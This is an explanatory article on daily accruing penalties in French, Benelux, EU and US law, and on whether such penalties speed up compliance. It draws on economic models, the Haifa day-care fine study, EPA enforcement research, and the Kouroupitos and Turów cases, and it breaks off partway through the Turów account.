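# Daily accruing penalties and whether they make technology firms comply quickly

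## What is a daily accruing penalty, and how does it differ from an ordinary fine?

A daily accruing penalty is a sum of money that grows each day a person or firm fails to obey a rule or order. A fixed fine costs a firm the same whether it obeys tomorrow or next year, while a daily penalty costs more the longer the firm delays. French courts developed an early form of it in the nineteenth century. Today regulators use such penalties against polluters, telephone companies, firms that mishandle personal data and firms that break competition law, and bills before the US Congress in 2026 would attach them to emergency orders that halt AI models.

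### Counting backwards and counting forwards

The term "daily accruing penalty" covers two devices. One is a per-day counting rule, under which an authority or court treats each day of a past violation as a separate violation when it works out the fine. US statutes often use this rule. The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, sets its maximum civil penalty "per day for each violation". If a factory discharges waste illegally for 200 days under a statute that allows $50,000 a day, the court starts from a maximum of $10 million and sets the fine at or below it. The owner learns the amount only at the end, perhaps years after the discharge stopped, when obeying can no longer reduce it. The rule may still deter violations because the maximum rises every day, but the owner doesn't know in advance how much each further day will add to the fine.

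A coercive penalty is meant to make a firm obey an order, whereas an ordinary fine punishes a past violation. The authority announces the penalty in advance, and a firm that obeys in time pays nothing. If the firm disobeys, the penalty starts, and it stops when the firm complies. EU law calls this a periodic penalty payment, French law an *astreinte* and Dutch law a *dwangsom*. Common-law courts get much the same result with civil contempt fines, which a party disobeying a court order can end by complying.

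The EU's 2003 competition regulation (EUR-Lex, 2009, consolidated text) provides for both fines that punish past conduct and daily penalties that press a firm to comply. Article 23 lets the European Commission fine a firm up to 10% of its turnover in the preceding business year. This fine also depends on time, because the Commission must consider how long the infringement lasted as well as how serious it was. Article 24 lets the Commission charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day after a date it sets, "in order to compel" the firm to obey. For a firm with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum fine would be €3.65 billion and the maximum daily penalty €5 million. At that rate the penalty would take 730 days to equal the maximum fine, so the pressure to comply has to come from the threat of further daily charges.

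Daily accruing penalties and ordinary fines are not always clearly distinct. A US statute may set a maximum daily penalty for disobeying an administrative order, so a firm under such an order knows roughly what each further day of disobedience could cost. But a court sets the actual amount afterwards, and may set it low.

### From the order to the money

A coercive penalty is attached to an order, such as an order to hand over documents, stop processing data or let a competitor connect. Legal systems differ on who may attach it. In France any judge may do so, even if neither party has asked, and the judge in charge of enforcement may add one to another judge's decision, according to French Business Law's English translation of the code, *Article L131-1 of the French Code of civil enforcement procedures*. The 1973 uniform law of Benelux, the economic union of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg,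 requires a request from one of the parties because its drafters feared that judges would otherwise routinely add the penalty to every judgment.

A regulator may have to complete procedural steps before it can threaten a daily penalty. Under the first EU competition regulation, from 1962 (also on EUR-Lex), the Commission had to hear the firm before it imposed a daily penalty. It also had to consult a committee of national officials, which could not meet until fourteen days after the notice calling the meeting. The 2003 regulation no longer requires a hearing before the threat itself, but it does require one before the Commission orders a firm to end an infringement or imposes an interim measure, and another before it fixes a reduced final sum. It does not require a hearing before decisions that demand information or order an inspection, which a daily penalty can also enforce.

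The grace period is the time between the order and the first day on which the penalty accrues. Benelux judges may grant one out of fairness to the debtor. Even without one, the penalty cannot start before service, the formal delivery of the judgment. The winning party has to arrange service, so it postpones the start if it delays. In EU competition cases, the Commission sets the start date in its decision. Under any system, the firm can disobey without incurring this penalty until the start date, so a long grace period can delay compliance more than any later dispute over the amount owed.

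The sum grows automatically from the start date. Under the Benelux law, a judge may suspend, reduce or cancel the penalty if the debtor cannot carry out the order, but not the part that accrued before compliance became impossible. Bankruptcy also stops the sum from growing, and so may a stay, which is a ruling that suspends the order or the penalty while a court hears a challenge.

Somebody must then show that the firm disobeyed. In a private lawsuit this mostly falls to the claimant, and in a regulator's case to its own staff. Disobeying an order to stop using certain data is harder to prove than disobeying an order to vacate a building, because the breach happens inside the firm. The Benelux drafters expected debtors to hide breaches. Under their rules, a claimant normally has six months to pursue each accrued sum, but that period does not run while the claimant could not reasonably have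 known of the breach. EU law lets the Commission use daily penalties to obtain the evidence itself. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, these penalties can back a demand for data, algorithms and information about testing, as the text in Prighter's *Periodic penalty payments* sets out.

Liquidation follows proof and fixes how much of the accrued penalty the firm owes. A French judge who liquidates a provisional astreinte considers the debtor's conduct and the difficulties it met, under the rule in French Business Law's *Article L131-4*. The judge must cancel all or part of the sum if an outside cause explains the delay. French law also has a definitive astreinte, whose rate a judge can't change at liquidation. A court can order one only after a provisional astreinte, and only for a set period, under French Business Law's *Article L131-2 of the French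 Code of civil enforcement procedures*. The Benelux countries rejected liquidation. Their claimants can collect the full sum under the first judgment, and if there is a dispute, a second judgment only establishes that the debtor owes the money and how much.

The Commission's approach is between the French and Benelux models. Once a firm has obeyed, the Commission may set the final amount below what the original decision would produce. The firm can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

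Collection is the last step, and in France a claimant cannot force payment until a judge has fixed the amount, a stage called liquidation. The claimant may secure a provisional sum in the meantime, according to French Business Law's *Article R131-3 of the French Code of civil enforcement procedures*. The judge's decision is provisionally enforceable at once, a rule that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2024), applied in a case about a challenge to such a decision. In Cours d'appel's *Action en liquidation* (2021), a French appeal court applied the ordinary five-year limitation period for personal claims to requests for liquidation. The Benelux drafters chose six months so that claimants could not wait while the debt grew. The Commission has five years to enforce a penalty from the day its decision becomes final.

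Unlike a grace period, these late delays leave the debt standing while the lawyers argue. But each step between accrual and payment gives the firm a chance to reduce the penalty, so it may treat an announced €100,000 a day as worth less.

### Rates and caps

The simplest rate is a fixed sum per day. A regulation on European Central Bank sanctions, also on EUR-Lex, generally limits the penalty to €10,000 a day for at most six months, or about €1.8 million in all. This is simple to calculate, but a large bank could easily ignore it.

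Setting the daily rate as a share of turnover adjusts it to the size of the firm. According to Prighter's *Periodic penalty payments*, the 5% ceiling in EU competition law also appears in the Digital Markets Act and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, where it applies to very large platforms and search engines. EU aviation rules reproduced in *Periodic penalty payments for non-cooperation* set a lower ceiling of 0.5% of average daily income or turnover for certificate holders that do not cooperate.

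A court can also increase the daily amount over time, for instance by doubling it every day or week, so that a small penalty becomes ruinous if the delay continues. A penalty that starts at €100,000 and doubles daily totals €6.3 million after six days and €12.7 million after seven.

A cap is the total at which the penalty stops growing. The EU's 5% ceiling limits only each day's charge, and Article 24 sets no cap. The Benelux law leaves caps to the judge. Its drafters thought them necessary in some cases because an enormous sum would discredit this kind of penalty, and because collecting it would hurt the debtor's other creditors, especially people who depend on maintenance payments.

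In a hypothetical case, a court serves an order on day 0 with a 30-day grace period, a penalty of €100,000 a day from day 31 and a cap of €10 million. After the grace period, the debt at the end of day *t* is €100,000 × (*t* − 30), up to the €10 million cap.

| End of day | Days charged | Debt with the cap | Debt without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| 60 | 30 | €3 million | €3 million |
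| 130 | 100 | €10 million | €10 million |
| 200 | 170 | €10 million | €17 million |

If the firm obeys on day 30, it owes nothing. On day 60 it owes €3 million and can still avoid the other €7 million. On day 130 it reaches the cap, and further disobedience adds nothing to what it owes. By day 200 the average cost has fallen to €50,000 a day, and it keeps falling. The firm must still obey the order, but a claimant who wants to renew the pressure has to apply for a new penalty. If the penalty had doubled each day, it would have reached the same cap on the seventh day of accrual, so escalation under a cap creates strong pressure for only a short time.

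The daily rate needed to make obeying cheaper than disobeying depends on how much the firm earns by disobeying, which is a separate calculation.

### From the astreinte to EU law

The coercive penalty, or astreinte, developed in response to a gap in French law. Under Article 1142 of the Civil Code of 1804, a person who failed to do what he had promised owed damages, in keeping with the medieval jurists' maxim that nobody can, strictly speaking, be forced to perform an act. French judges increasingly wanted to order the act itself. The jurist Philippe Fouchard, in *L'injonction judiciaire et l'exécution en nature*, described the astreinte as their indirect means of coercion.

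Over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, French courts used the word *astreinte* for several things, including plain damages counted by the day. The Cour de cassation separated the astreinte from damages on 20 October 1959. According to University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Contract Law — Damages — Astreinte*, the court treated the astreinte as a way of overcoming a debtor's reluctance, so the final amount need not match the creditor's loss.

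The neighbouring countries disagreed about whether judges could impose daily penalties without a statute. Belgium's highest court held in 1924 that they could not, but lower courts kept ordering them and called the sums damages. Luxembourg's highest court accepted the penalty, known as the astreinte, in 1925. The Dutch supreme court refused it in 1914 and 1921, and parliament introduced it by statute in 1932 as the dwangsom. The three governments signed a uniform law in 1973. It took effect in the Netherlands and Luxembourg in October 1978 and in Belgium in March 1980, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Benelux Convention on the Uniform Law on Penalty Payments*.

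The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, had by then adopted daily penalties for use by regulators. Its 1962 regulation allowed penalties of 50 to 1,000 units of account, the accounting currency of the time, per day. The top fine for a competition infringement was at least a million units, so even the highest daily penalty would have taken at least 1,000 days to match it. The 2003 regulation replaced the fixed amounts with a share of turnover but kept the Commission's power to set a lower final penalty once a firm had obeyed.

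### How to tell whether a daily penalty worked

The Benelux drafters had no doubt that the penalty was effective. They wrote that Dutch debtors very rarely disobeyed, because courts set the sum so high that obeying was plainly cheaper. This is some evidence of court practice, but it comes from an official memorandum in favour of the law and has no figures behind it. It also doesn't cover how quickly debtors obeyed, so one who gave in after five months would still count as having obeyed.

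Compliance time runs from the day of the order to the day when the regulator, the court or an independent checker confirms that the firm has done what the order required. It includes the grace period, because the authority chose that delay. The firm's own announcement does not count as the end date, because it may come weeks earlier and may turn out to be wrong. In the invented case above, a firm that obeys on day 25, with confirmation the same day, has taken 25 days and paid nothing.

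A firm that complies quickly may have reasons other than the penalty. It may have planned the change anyway, or feared a ban, a larger fine or the loss of customers. The penalty is more likely to be the cause if the firm ignored the same order until the court added a daily sum, or if it obeyed just before the first charge. It is less likely to be the cause if the firm kept refusing after the penalty reached its cap and complied only after losing an appeal. The fact that a firm paid nothing is weak evidence by itself, because the firm may have obeyed in time or nobody may have checked.

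## When should a daily penalty make a firm comply quickly?

A firm that cares only about money will obey an order once another day of delay costs it more than the day brings in. Suppose a regulator orders a firm to stop a profitable practice and attaches a daily penalty. The firm's choice then depends on five quantities:

- *g* is the profit that the firm makes from each day of delay, after any extra legal costs.
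- *d* is the penalty for each day.
- *p* is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the firm ends up paying.
- *T* is the number of years between the day of disobedience and the payment.
- *r* is the yearly return that the firm earns on money it has not yet paid out.

A sum *d* due in *T* years costs the firm only *d*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today, because that smaller amount, invested at *r*, would grow to *d* by the due date. Multiplying by *p* allows for the chance that the firm never pays. Delay stops paying when

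*p* · *d* / (1 + *r*)^*T* > *g*

The left side is the effective penalty, which can be far below the amount stated in the order. The table applies the rule to a firm that gains €2 million a day from delay and earns 10% a year on its money.

| Penalty per day | Chance of paying | Wait | Effective penalty | Result of one more day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | Certain | None | €1 million | €1 million gain |
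| €3 million | Certain | None | €3 million | €1 million loss |
| €3 million | One in three | None | €1 million | €1 million gain |
| €3 million | One in three | Four years | €0.68 million | €1.32 million gain |

The €1 million daily penalty fails even if the firm pays immediately, because after 100 days the firm has made €200 million and owes only €100 million. The €3 million penalty would work if payment were certain and immediate, but a one-in-three chance of paying makes it no stronger than the €1 million penalty. If any payment would also come four years late, the regulator would have to charge about €8.8 million a day to make delay unprofitable. In this example, the wait weakens the penalty less than the uncertainty does. If the firm were certain to pay after four years, the €3 million penalty would be worth €2.05 million a day, just above the €2 million the firm makes from delay. Interest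 on the unpaid debt also strengthens the penalty, and a rate equal to *r* cancels the effect of the wait.

The chance that a firm pays the full penalty can easily be as low as one in three, because the authority has to notice the breach, prove it and defend the full sum at liquidation. If the firm gives each step a 70% chance of success, the overall chance is 34%. A one-in-three chance reduces the EU's ceiling of 5% of daily turnover to an expected 1.67%, so delay is profitable whenever the disputed practice earns more than that in profit each day.

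As long as the five quantities stay constant, the firm should obey either on the last free day of the grace period or not at all. Obeying earlier gives up *g* and saves nothing, and if the first charged day of delay is worth its cost, so is every later day. A firm that obeys after 70 days either needed the time to do the work or responded to a change, such as a ruling that raised *p*.

### Expected penalties and risk

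The delay rule applies an older theory of crime to one day at a time and also accounts for the wait. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if it offers them more expected utility than other uses of their time and resources. For an offence with income *Y*, fine *f* and chance of conviction *p*, the expected utility is *p*·*U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*U*(*Y*), where *U* measures how much the offender values an income. If the offender is indifferent to risk, only the product *p*·*f* matters, so doubling the fine makes up for halving the chance of conviction.

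Becker also used the model to examine a common view among judges, that certainty deters more than severity. The model supports this view only if offenders like risk, and he cited estimates for seven felonies in US states that were consistent with this. A firm that dislikes risk would respond more to the size of a penalty than to its likelihood. This matters for daily penalties because one lawsuit usually settles all the accrued days together. After a year at €3 million a day, the firm in the example has gained €730 million and faces a one-in-three chance of owing €1.095 billion. Its average net gain is €365 million, but if it has to pay, it loses €365 million. A firm that couldn't survive that loss might comply even though delay is more profitable on average.

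Raising the daily fine *d* costs the public almost nothing, since a fine only moves money from one party to another, but raising the chance of conviction *p* takes investigators and judges. For risk-neutral offenders, Becker's cheapest policy is therefore a very high fine with a very low chance of conviction. Because a high fine costs the public so little to enact, a large daily maximum in a statute or bill, including the US bills on AI, is weak evidence of a large effective penalty.

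### Caps, appeals, costs and rivals

A cap on the total penalty changes the calculation most. Suppose a firm gains €2 million a day from delay and is certain to pay a penalty of €3 million a day, immediately, up to €90 million. It reaches the cap on day 30, with a net loss of €30 million. After that it keeps gaining €2 million a day with no further penalty, so it breaks even on day 45. If it expects to continue the practice for longer than that, it makes more money by disobeying from the start. Tripling the penalty to €9 million a day means the firm reaches the cap on day 10, but it still breaks even on day 45, because that date is the cap divided by the daily gain, *g*. A firm that expects to hold out for two years would gain €1.46 billion and pay €90 million.

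The next complication is a chance that a court annuls the order and returns the money. Suppose there is no cap, the penalty is €3 million a day and the firm gives itself a 40% chance of winning after four years. The terms of payment decide what it should do:

- If it pays each day's charge at once and would get the money back without interest, the effective penalty is €2.18 million, so it should obey.
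- If the refund would carry 10% interest, the effective penalty falls to €1.8 million and delay pays.
- If it pays nothing until the judgment, the effective penalty is only €1.23 million.

A firm that obeys an unlawful order may never recover the profit it gave up. A firm with a good legal case therefore has a reason to delay, and a stronger one if the penalty is stayed.

Complying may also require a one-off expense, such as rebuilding a product. If the firm must spend €50 million sooner or later, each day of delay saves only the interest, about €13,700 at 10% a year. The expense matters much more if the firm might avoid it. With a 40% chance of annulment, waiting for the judgment saves an expected €20 million. Over a 30-day wait, that adds about €670,000 a day to the gain from delay, but over several years it adds very little a day. One-off costs therefore delay compliance most when a ruling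 is near. The work also takes time. A firm can often finish sooner by hiring more people or switching off the whole product, which is worthwhile as long as each day saved costs less than the effective penalty minus *g*. However high the daily penalty, the firm cannot comply sooner than the fastest available method allows.

A firm that complies may lose customers to a rival. If each day of compliance loses it customers worth €1.5 million in later profits, the firm gains €3.5 million from each day of delay, and a daily penalty of €3 million is too small even if the firm is certain to pay it. An order that binds the whole industry removes the extra €1.5 million.

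A firm with no assets in the jurisdiction can ignore a daily penalty of any size, unless courts elsewhere will collect the debt. If a firm's only local assets are €20 million in bank accounts, that sum in effect caps the penalty, and a penalty of €3 million a day reaches the cap on the seventh day. Either firm may still comply if it fears losing local customers, or the payment services and app stores through which it reaches them.

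### Why a doubling penalty overtakes any gain

A court that doubles the penalty every day doesn't need to know the firm's daily gain, *g*, whereas a fixed daily penalty that starts too low stays too low. If the firm gains €2 million a day and the penalty starts at €1,000, the daily charge exceeds the daily gain on day 12. The total debt exceeds the total gain on day 15, at €32.8 million against €30 million. For a firm that gains €200 million a day, the daily charge exceeds the daily gain on day 19, only seven days later. Uncertain and late payment also does little to weaken the penalty. If the firm has a one-in-three chance of paying and a four-year wait before it pays, the charge outweighs the €2 million gain on day 15 instead of day 12. Each doubling of the gain, or halving of the probability of payment, *p*, adds one day.

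A doubling penalty is weak at the start, because over the first 11 days the firm pays about €2 million in total and gains €22 million. A court that wants the firm to comply by the next day has to set the opening charge above the firm's daily gain. Doubling then helps only if the court has underestimated that gain.

Doubling, which some US judges have used against technology firms, also creates risks. By day 30 the debt in the example is €1.07 trillion. A firm that expects no court to collect such a sum will discount it, so *p* falls as the debt grows. Becker similarly mentioned that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. People can also be slower to pay larger debts. *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance* (Dusek, Pardo and Traxler, 2020), a study of speeding tickets, found that a 1% larger sum reduced on-time payment by 0.23 percentage points. Corporations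 may behave differently from drivers, but the result is a reason not to assume that *p* stays fixed as *d* rises.

Once the debt exceeds everything the firm owns, another day of penalties costs its owners nothing more, so the pressure to comply ends. If the penalty doubles daily, a firm that misreads the order in good faith for ten days faces a charge on day 11 that is 1,024 times the first. To avoid such charges, a firm may shut down lawful services that the order doesn't cover.

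### Is the penalty a price or a sanction?

So far the firm has treated the penalty as an ordinary business cost. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter argued that economists who see all law this way miss the distinction between prices and sanctions. The summary of his article published with Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* defines a price as money charged for something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for something it forbids. A price rises smoothly, so people who buy slightly more pay slightly more. A sanction makes the cost jump at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. Most people stay well within that line, so their behavior depends on where officials draw it and hardly responds to a moderate change in the penalty. Under a price, many people are nearly indifferent between their options, so a small change in the price affects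 what they do.

Cooter advises officials to set a price equal to the harm when they can measure it but don't know how much of the activity is best, and to use a sanction when they know the right amount but can't measure the harm in each case. An authority that orders a firm to stop has already decided that the right amount is zero, so it needs a sanction larger than any plausible gain.

A daily penalty is legally a sanction, but it works like a price. Each extra day of delay costs the firm *d* more, with no jump after the first charge unless the firm also risks something harsher, such as a ban or a prison sentence for its managers. Unlike prices, sanctions in Cooter's account usually also vary with the offender's state of mind, as when a court charges more for deliberate defiance.

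In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, the philosopher Mark Migotti (2024) accepts that some penalties can easily look like prices but rejects the argument that the two are equivalent because both attach costs to actions. His objection is persuasive about what the law means, since a firm that pays every day is still disobeying. It is less persuasive about how firms will behave, because managers may treat the payment as permission anyway.

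### The day-care experiment

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested the effect of introducing a small fine for picking up children late from day care, where the contract had set no penalty. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents arrived ten or more minutes late. They added the fines to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels and dropped them at the start of week 17. The other four centres never charged a fine.

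| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. The simple model can explain why the fine didn't stop parents from coming late, since an hour of babysitting cost more (15 to 20 shekels), but it can't explain why lateness increased.

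Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them. One is that parents had feared a centre might do something worse if they were late too often, such as exclude the child, and took the fine as a sign that it would not. The other is that parents had felt they should not exploit a teacher's kindness, but felt free to be late once they could pay for it. The first explanation applies more readily to companies, because a firm that fears a ban may take a modest daily penalty as a sign that the regulator will go no further.

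The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by the economics website Econlib in 2005, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records from the first day-care study and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the design in ten centres for 18 weeks, recorded each family's delays and got the managers to agree to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

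Researchers got the opposite result when they put the day-care situation, and a similar one about income tax, to online survey respondents. Fines improved compliance, and respondents returned to their earlier answers once the fines ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents did at real centres, but they suggest that the effect depends on the setting.

In the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, a fine had the opposite effect from the one in Haifa. Late pickups at the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine was introduced, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The study only compares one year with the next, and the town's approach differed from Haifa's in three ways at once. The town first consulted parents and explained the burden on staff, its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents'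 income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. In Haifa, every late parent immediately owed the maximum fine, whether they were ten minutes late or an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

### Predictions for real orders

If daily penalties work as they do in the model, compliance dates should cluster just before the first charge, and extending the grace period should delay compliance by about as many days. The same daily rate should make a firm comply quickly when the practice earns little, but should not make it comply when the practice is central to its business. Raising the rate should make no difference unless the effective penalty crosses *g*, so a firm that ignores €1 million a day may also ignore €1.5 million but comply at €3 million.

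Firms are likely to hold out more often where courts have a record of reducing penalties, or where nobody collects the penalty until the last appeal ends. A firm that is still disobeying when its penalty reaches the cap is likely to continue until something else changes. Penalties that keep doubling should bring compliance within days or a couple of weeks, even from firms that gain a great deal by disobeying.

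If firms respond as the parents in the Haifa day-care experiment did, some should become slower to comply after the announcement of a modest daily penalty that replaces a vague but serious threat. They would pay without much protest and continue the penalized conduct. The delay model does not predict this.

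## Did per-day fines speed up compliance with environmental law?

Environmental law uses both kinds of daily penalty. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fines polluters under a per-day counting rule, and economists have studied how plants respond to its fines. In the EU, the Court of Justice imposes coercive penalties on member states that disobey its judgments. Two of its cases, over a rubbish tip in Crete and a coal mine in Poland, are dated precisely enough that we can count the days between order and compliance.

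### How US law counts the days

The Clean Air Act, like the Clean Water Act, sets a maximum penalty per day for each violation, and the EPA adjusts both maximums for inflation. The EPA's rule of 8 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) raised them to $124,426 under the Clean Air Act and $68,445 under the Clean Water Act. A plant that exceeds two separate air limits for 100 days commits 200 violations and faces up to $24.9 million in penalties.

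Some permits limit the average discharge over a month. Federal appeals courts have generally counted a breach of that limit as a violation on every day of the month, so under the Clean Water Act a breach in a 30-day month can lead to penalties of up to $2.05 million.

Under the Clean Air Act, once the EPA has notified a firm of a violation and made an initial showing that it probably continued, the law also presumes that it continued every day from the date of notice, except on days when the firm proves it complied. The days of violation therefore add up much as they do under a coercive penalty. The landowners in *Sackett v. EPA* and the company in *General Electric v. Jackson* went to court over the pressure that uncertain, growing sums of this kind create.

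### From the maximum to the actual penalty

Since 1984 the EPA has calculated settlement penalties by adding two amounts, using the statutory maximum only as a cap. Its staff first estimate the economic benefit the firm gained by not complying. They then add an amount for gravity, which depends on the harm or risk, the importance of the rule, the size of the firm and the length of the violation. They may adjust the gravity amount for the firm's cooperation and past record, and they may accept less if the firm can't pay or the government might lose at trial.

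Suppose a plant delays buying a $10 million filter for two years and saves $500,000 a year in running costs. If the firm earns 8% a year on its money, the delay is worth $1.66 million, and the saved running costs bring the economic benefit to about $2.7 million. Adding $500,000 for the gravity of the violation, the EPA would ask for about $3.2 million. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting 730 days is $90.8 million.

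The length of a violation adds little to the gravity amount. The EPA's 1991 policy for factories and other fixed sources of air pollution added $15,000 for a violation of seven to twelve months and $55,000 for one of nearly five years. The statutory maximum at the time was $25,000 per day.

Most of what a firm pays for one more day of delay is therefore the profit it made that day. The policy sets the daily penalty, *d*, only slightly above the daily gain, *g*, so delay is unprofitable only if the firm is nearly certain to pay. In the example, the chance of paying must exceed 84%, and few firms face a chance that high.

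Most cases settle before anyone publicly counts the days of violation, so the gap between the maximum and actual penalty is easiest to see in a case that went to trial. In December 2010 two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil over unauthorised emissions from its refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas, under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to sue. In 2017 the judge counted 16,386 days of violations, which gave a maximum penalty of about $573 million. He put the economic benefit to ExxonMobil at about $14.25 million and set the penalty at $19.95 million, which was 3.5% of the maximum, or about $1,200 per day of violation. After an appeal he cut the penalty to $14.25 million in 2021, and the appeals court let that sum stand in December 2024, 14 years after the groups sued.

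A US settlement can also include a true coercive penalty. The EPA and the firm often put their agreement into a consent decree, a court order that sets deadlines for installing equipment and a fixed sum for each day the firm is late. The best-known statistical studies of environmental fines don't examine these daily penalties.

### What the statistical studies measured

These studies show that fines reduce violations, but they cover fines in general. None of them measures how many days a plant took to obey an order or compares daily penalties with fixed ones.

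Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution from US pulp and paper mills. The mills report their discharges every month, so they could compare violations with the fines that regulators had recently imposed on each mill and on others in its state. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by an average of two-thirds in the following year, for example from 3% of months to about 1%.

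The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Managers who see a neighbour pay a fine conclude that the regulator is serious, which raises their estimate of *p*, the chance of paying in the delay rule. One more fine reduced violations substantially more than one more inspection did, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

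The result supports fines over warnings, but the study measures only whether a fine was issued. A mill that avoided violations for a year after a neighbour's fine may have had no order against it and may not have known how that fine was calculated.

Regulators inspect and punish the worst plants most, which can make enforcement look useless or even harmful in such comparisons. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found a positive link between enforcement and compliance only after correcting for this. Plants that belonged to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. This is some reason to expect large companies to pay more attention to sanctions than to inspections, though 1980s paper companies differ greatly from technology firms.

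In their review *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded that inspections and sanctions reduce later violations at the targeted plant and at others, and can also lower emissions at plants that already comply. Studies have been less clear about whether to raise the chance of a fine or its size. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, earlier studies of regulatory compliance had estimated the two effects separately, without formally comparing them.

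*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) comes closest to addressing how quickly plants comply. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA and the states label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator" and subject it to more scrutiny and higher fines until it resolves them. Investing in pollution control therefore saves the plant both the current fine and the larger ones that would follow.

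Nobody can observe the same plants without this escalation, so the three economists built a model in which each plant decides when to invest, and fitted it to enforcement records. When they simulated flat fines that ignored a plant's record, pollution damage rose by 164%. The figure depends on the model, but the escalation works similarly to a doubling penalty, because the threat of harsher treatment later makes a plant act sooner, and plants that act soon pay little. The escalation here follows a plant's regulatory status over months and years, so the study provides little evidence about whether a charge that rises each day would work within a week.

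### Kouroupitos: 237 days

In the EU, the Court of Justice can impose a penalty on a member state that has ignored a judgment against it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced this power, and the Court first used it against Greece. In 1987 the European Commission had received a complaint about uncontrolled dumping in the river Kouroupitos in Crete, 200 metres from the sea. The waste came from military bases, hospitals and industry, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice orders Greece to pay a penalty payment* (2000).

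| Date | Event | Days since the penalty judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 1992 | The Court finds that Greece has broken EU waste law | – |
| 4 July 2000 | The Court orders Greece to pay €20,000 for each further day of delay | 0 |
| About 1 November 2000 | The Commission demands €1.76 million for July to September | About 120 |
| 20 November 2000 | The Commission discloses that Greece has paid nothing | 139 |
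| 22 December 2000 | Greece makes its first payment | 171 |
| 26 February 2001 | Greece closes the tip | 237 |
| 8 March 2001 | Greece tells the Commission, which checks the claim | 247 |
| 27 March 2001 | By this date the Commission has confirmed the closure | 266 |

Greece paid €4.72 million in all, according to *Juridische procedures tegen Griekenland wegens illegale afvaldump op Kreta*, a Dutch parliamentary website's account of the case. That equals exactly 236 days at €20,000 a day. Agence Europe (2001), a Brussels news agency, reported the date of the closure and the Commission's check. Compliance took between 247 and 266 days, counted to the Commission's confirmation.

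The daily penalty probably helped. Greece ignored the first judgment for more than eight years but closed the tip within eight months of the second, as you would expect if the penalty made the difference. But €20,000 a day is only €7.3 million a year, a small amount for a national government, and Greece did not hurry to pay it. Agence Europe's *Commission demands amount of fine inflicted on Greece* (2000) reported that Greece had not told the Commission what it planned to do when the first demand went out. According to edie's *Greece begins to pay dumping fine*, Greece started paying only after a threat to withhold EU aid, so that threat may have mattered more than the daily penalty.

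The tip was also easy to give up, because Greece could move the waste to a temporary storage site while it prepared a permanent one, and nobody's electricity or income depended on the old tip. Even so, the Commission stopped the penalty before Greece had finished cleaning up. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, said she was satisfied that the dumping had stopped but that "a big clean-up job" remained (*Reprieved at last!*, Down To Earth, 2001). The Commission later opened a new case over the failure to clean up the site.

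Greece's record since Kouroupitos suggests that the fine did not make it comply sooner with later judgments. In 2014 the Court ruled against Greece over a landfill on the island of Zakynthos, which went on receiving waste until the end of 2017. Greece had still not complied 11 years after that judgment, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) imposed a lump sum of €5.5 million and €12,500 for each further day of delay. The daily rate was lower than the one for Kouroupitos 25 years earlier. Investigate Europe (2024), a group of journalists, reported that Italy and Greece had paid millions in fines instead of resolving breaches of EU law.

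In these cases the daily penalty comes only after two full lawsuits, so most of the delay happens before it starts. The Court's emergency procedure is much faster.

### Turów: 258 days, and the mine never stopped

Turów is an open-cast lignite mine in south-western Poland, close to the Czech and German borders. PGE, a state-controlled Polish utility, runs the mine and the neighbouring power station it supplies. In March 2020 Poland's climate minister extended the mining permit by six years under a law that required no environmental impact assessment. The Czech Republic sued in February 2021 and asked the Court to stop the mining until it had decided the case.

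On 21 May 2021 the Court's vice-president, sitting alone, ordered Poland to stop extracting lignite at the Turów mine immediately. She found that the Czech arguments appeared well founded at first sight, but did not decide whether the permit was unlawful. She considered the matter urgent because the mine was drawing groundwater out of Czech territory, which could threaten drinking water, and nobody could undo that damage later (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine*, 2021).

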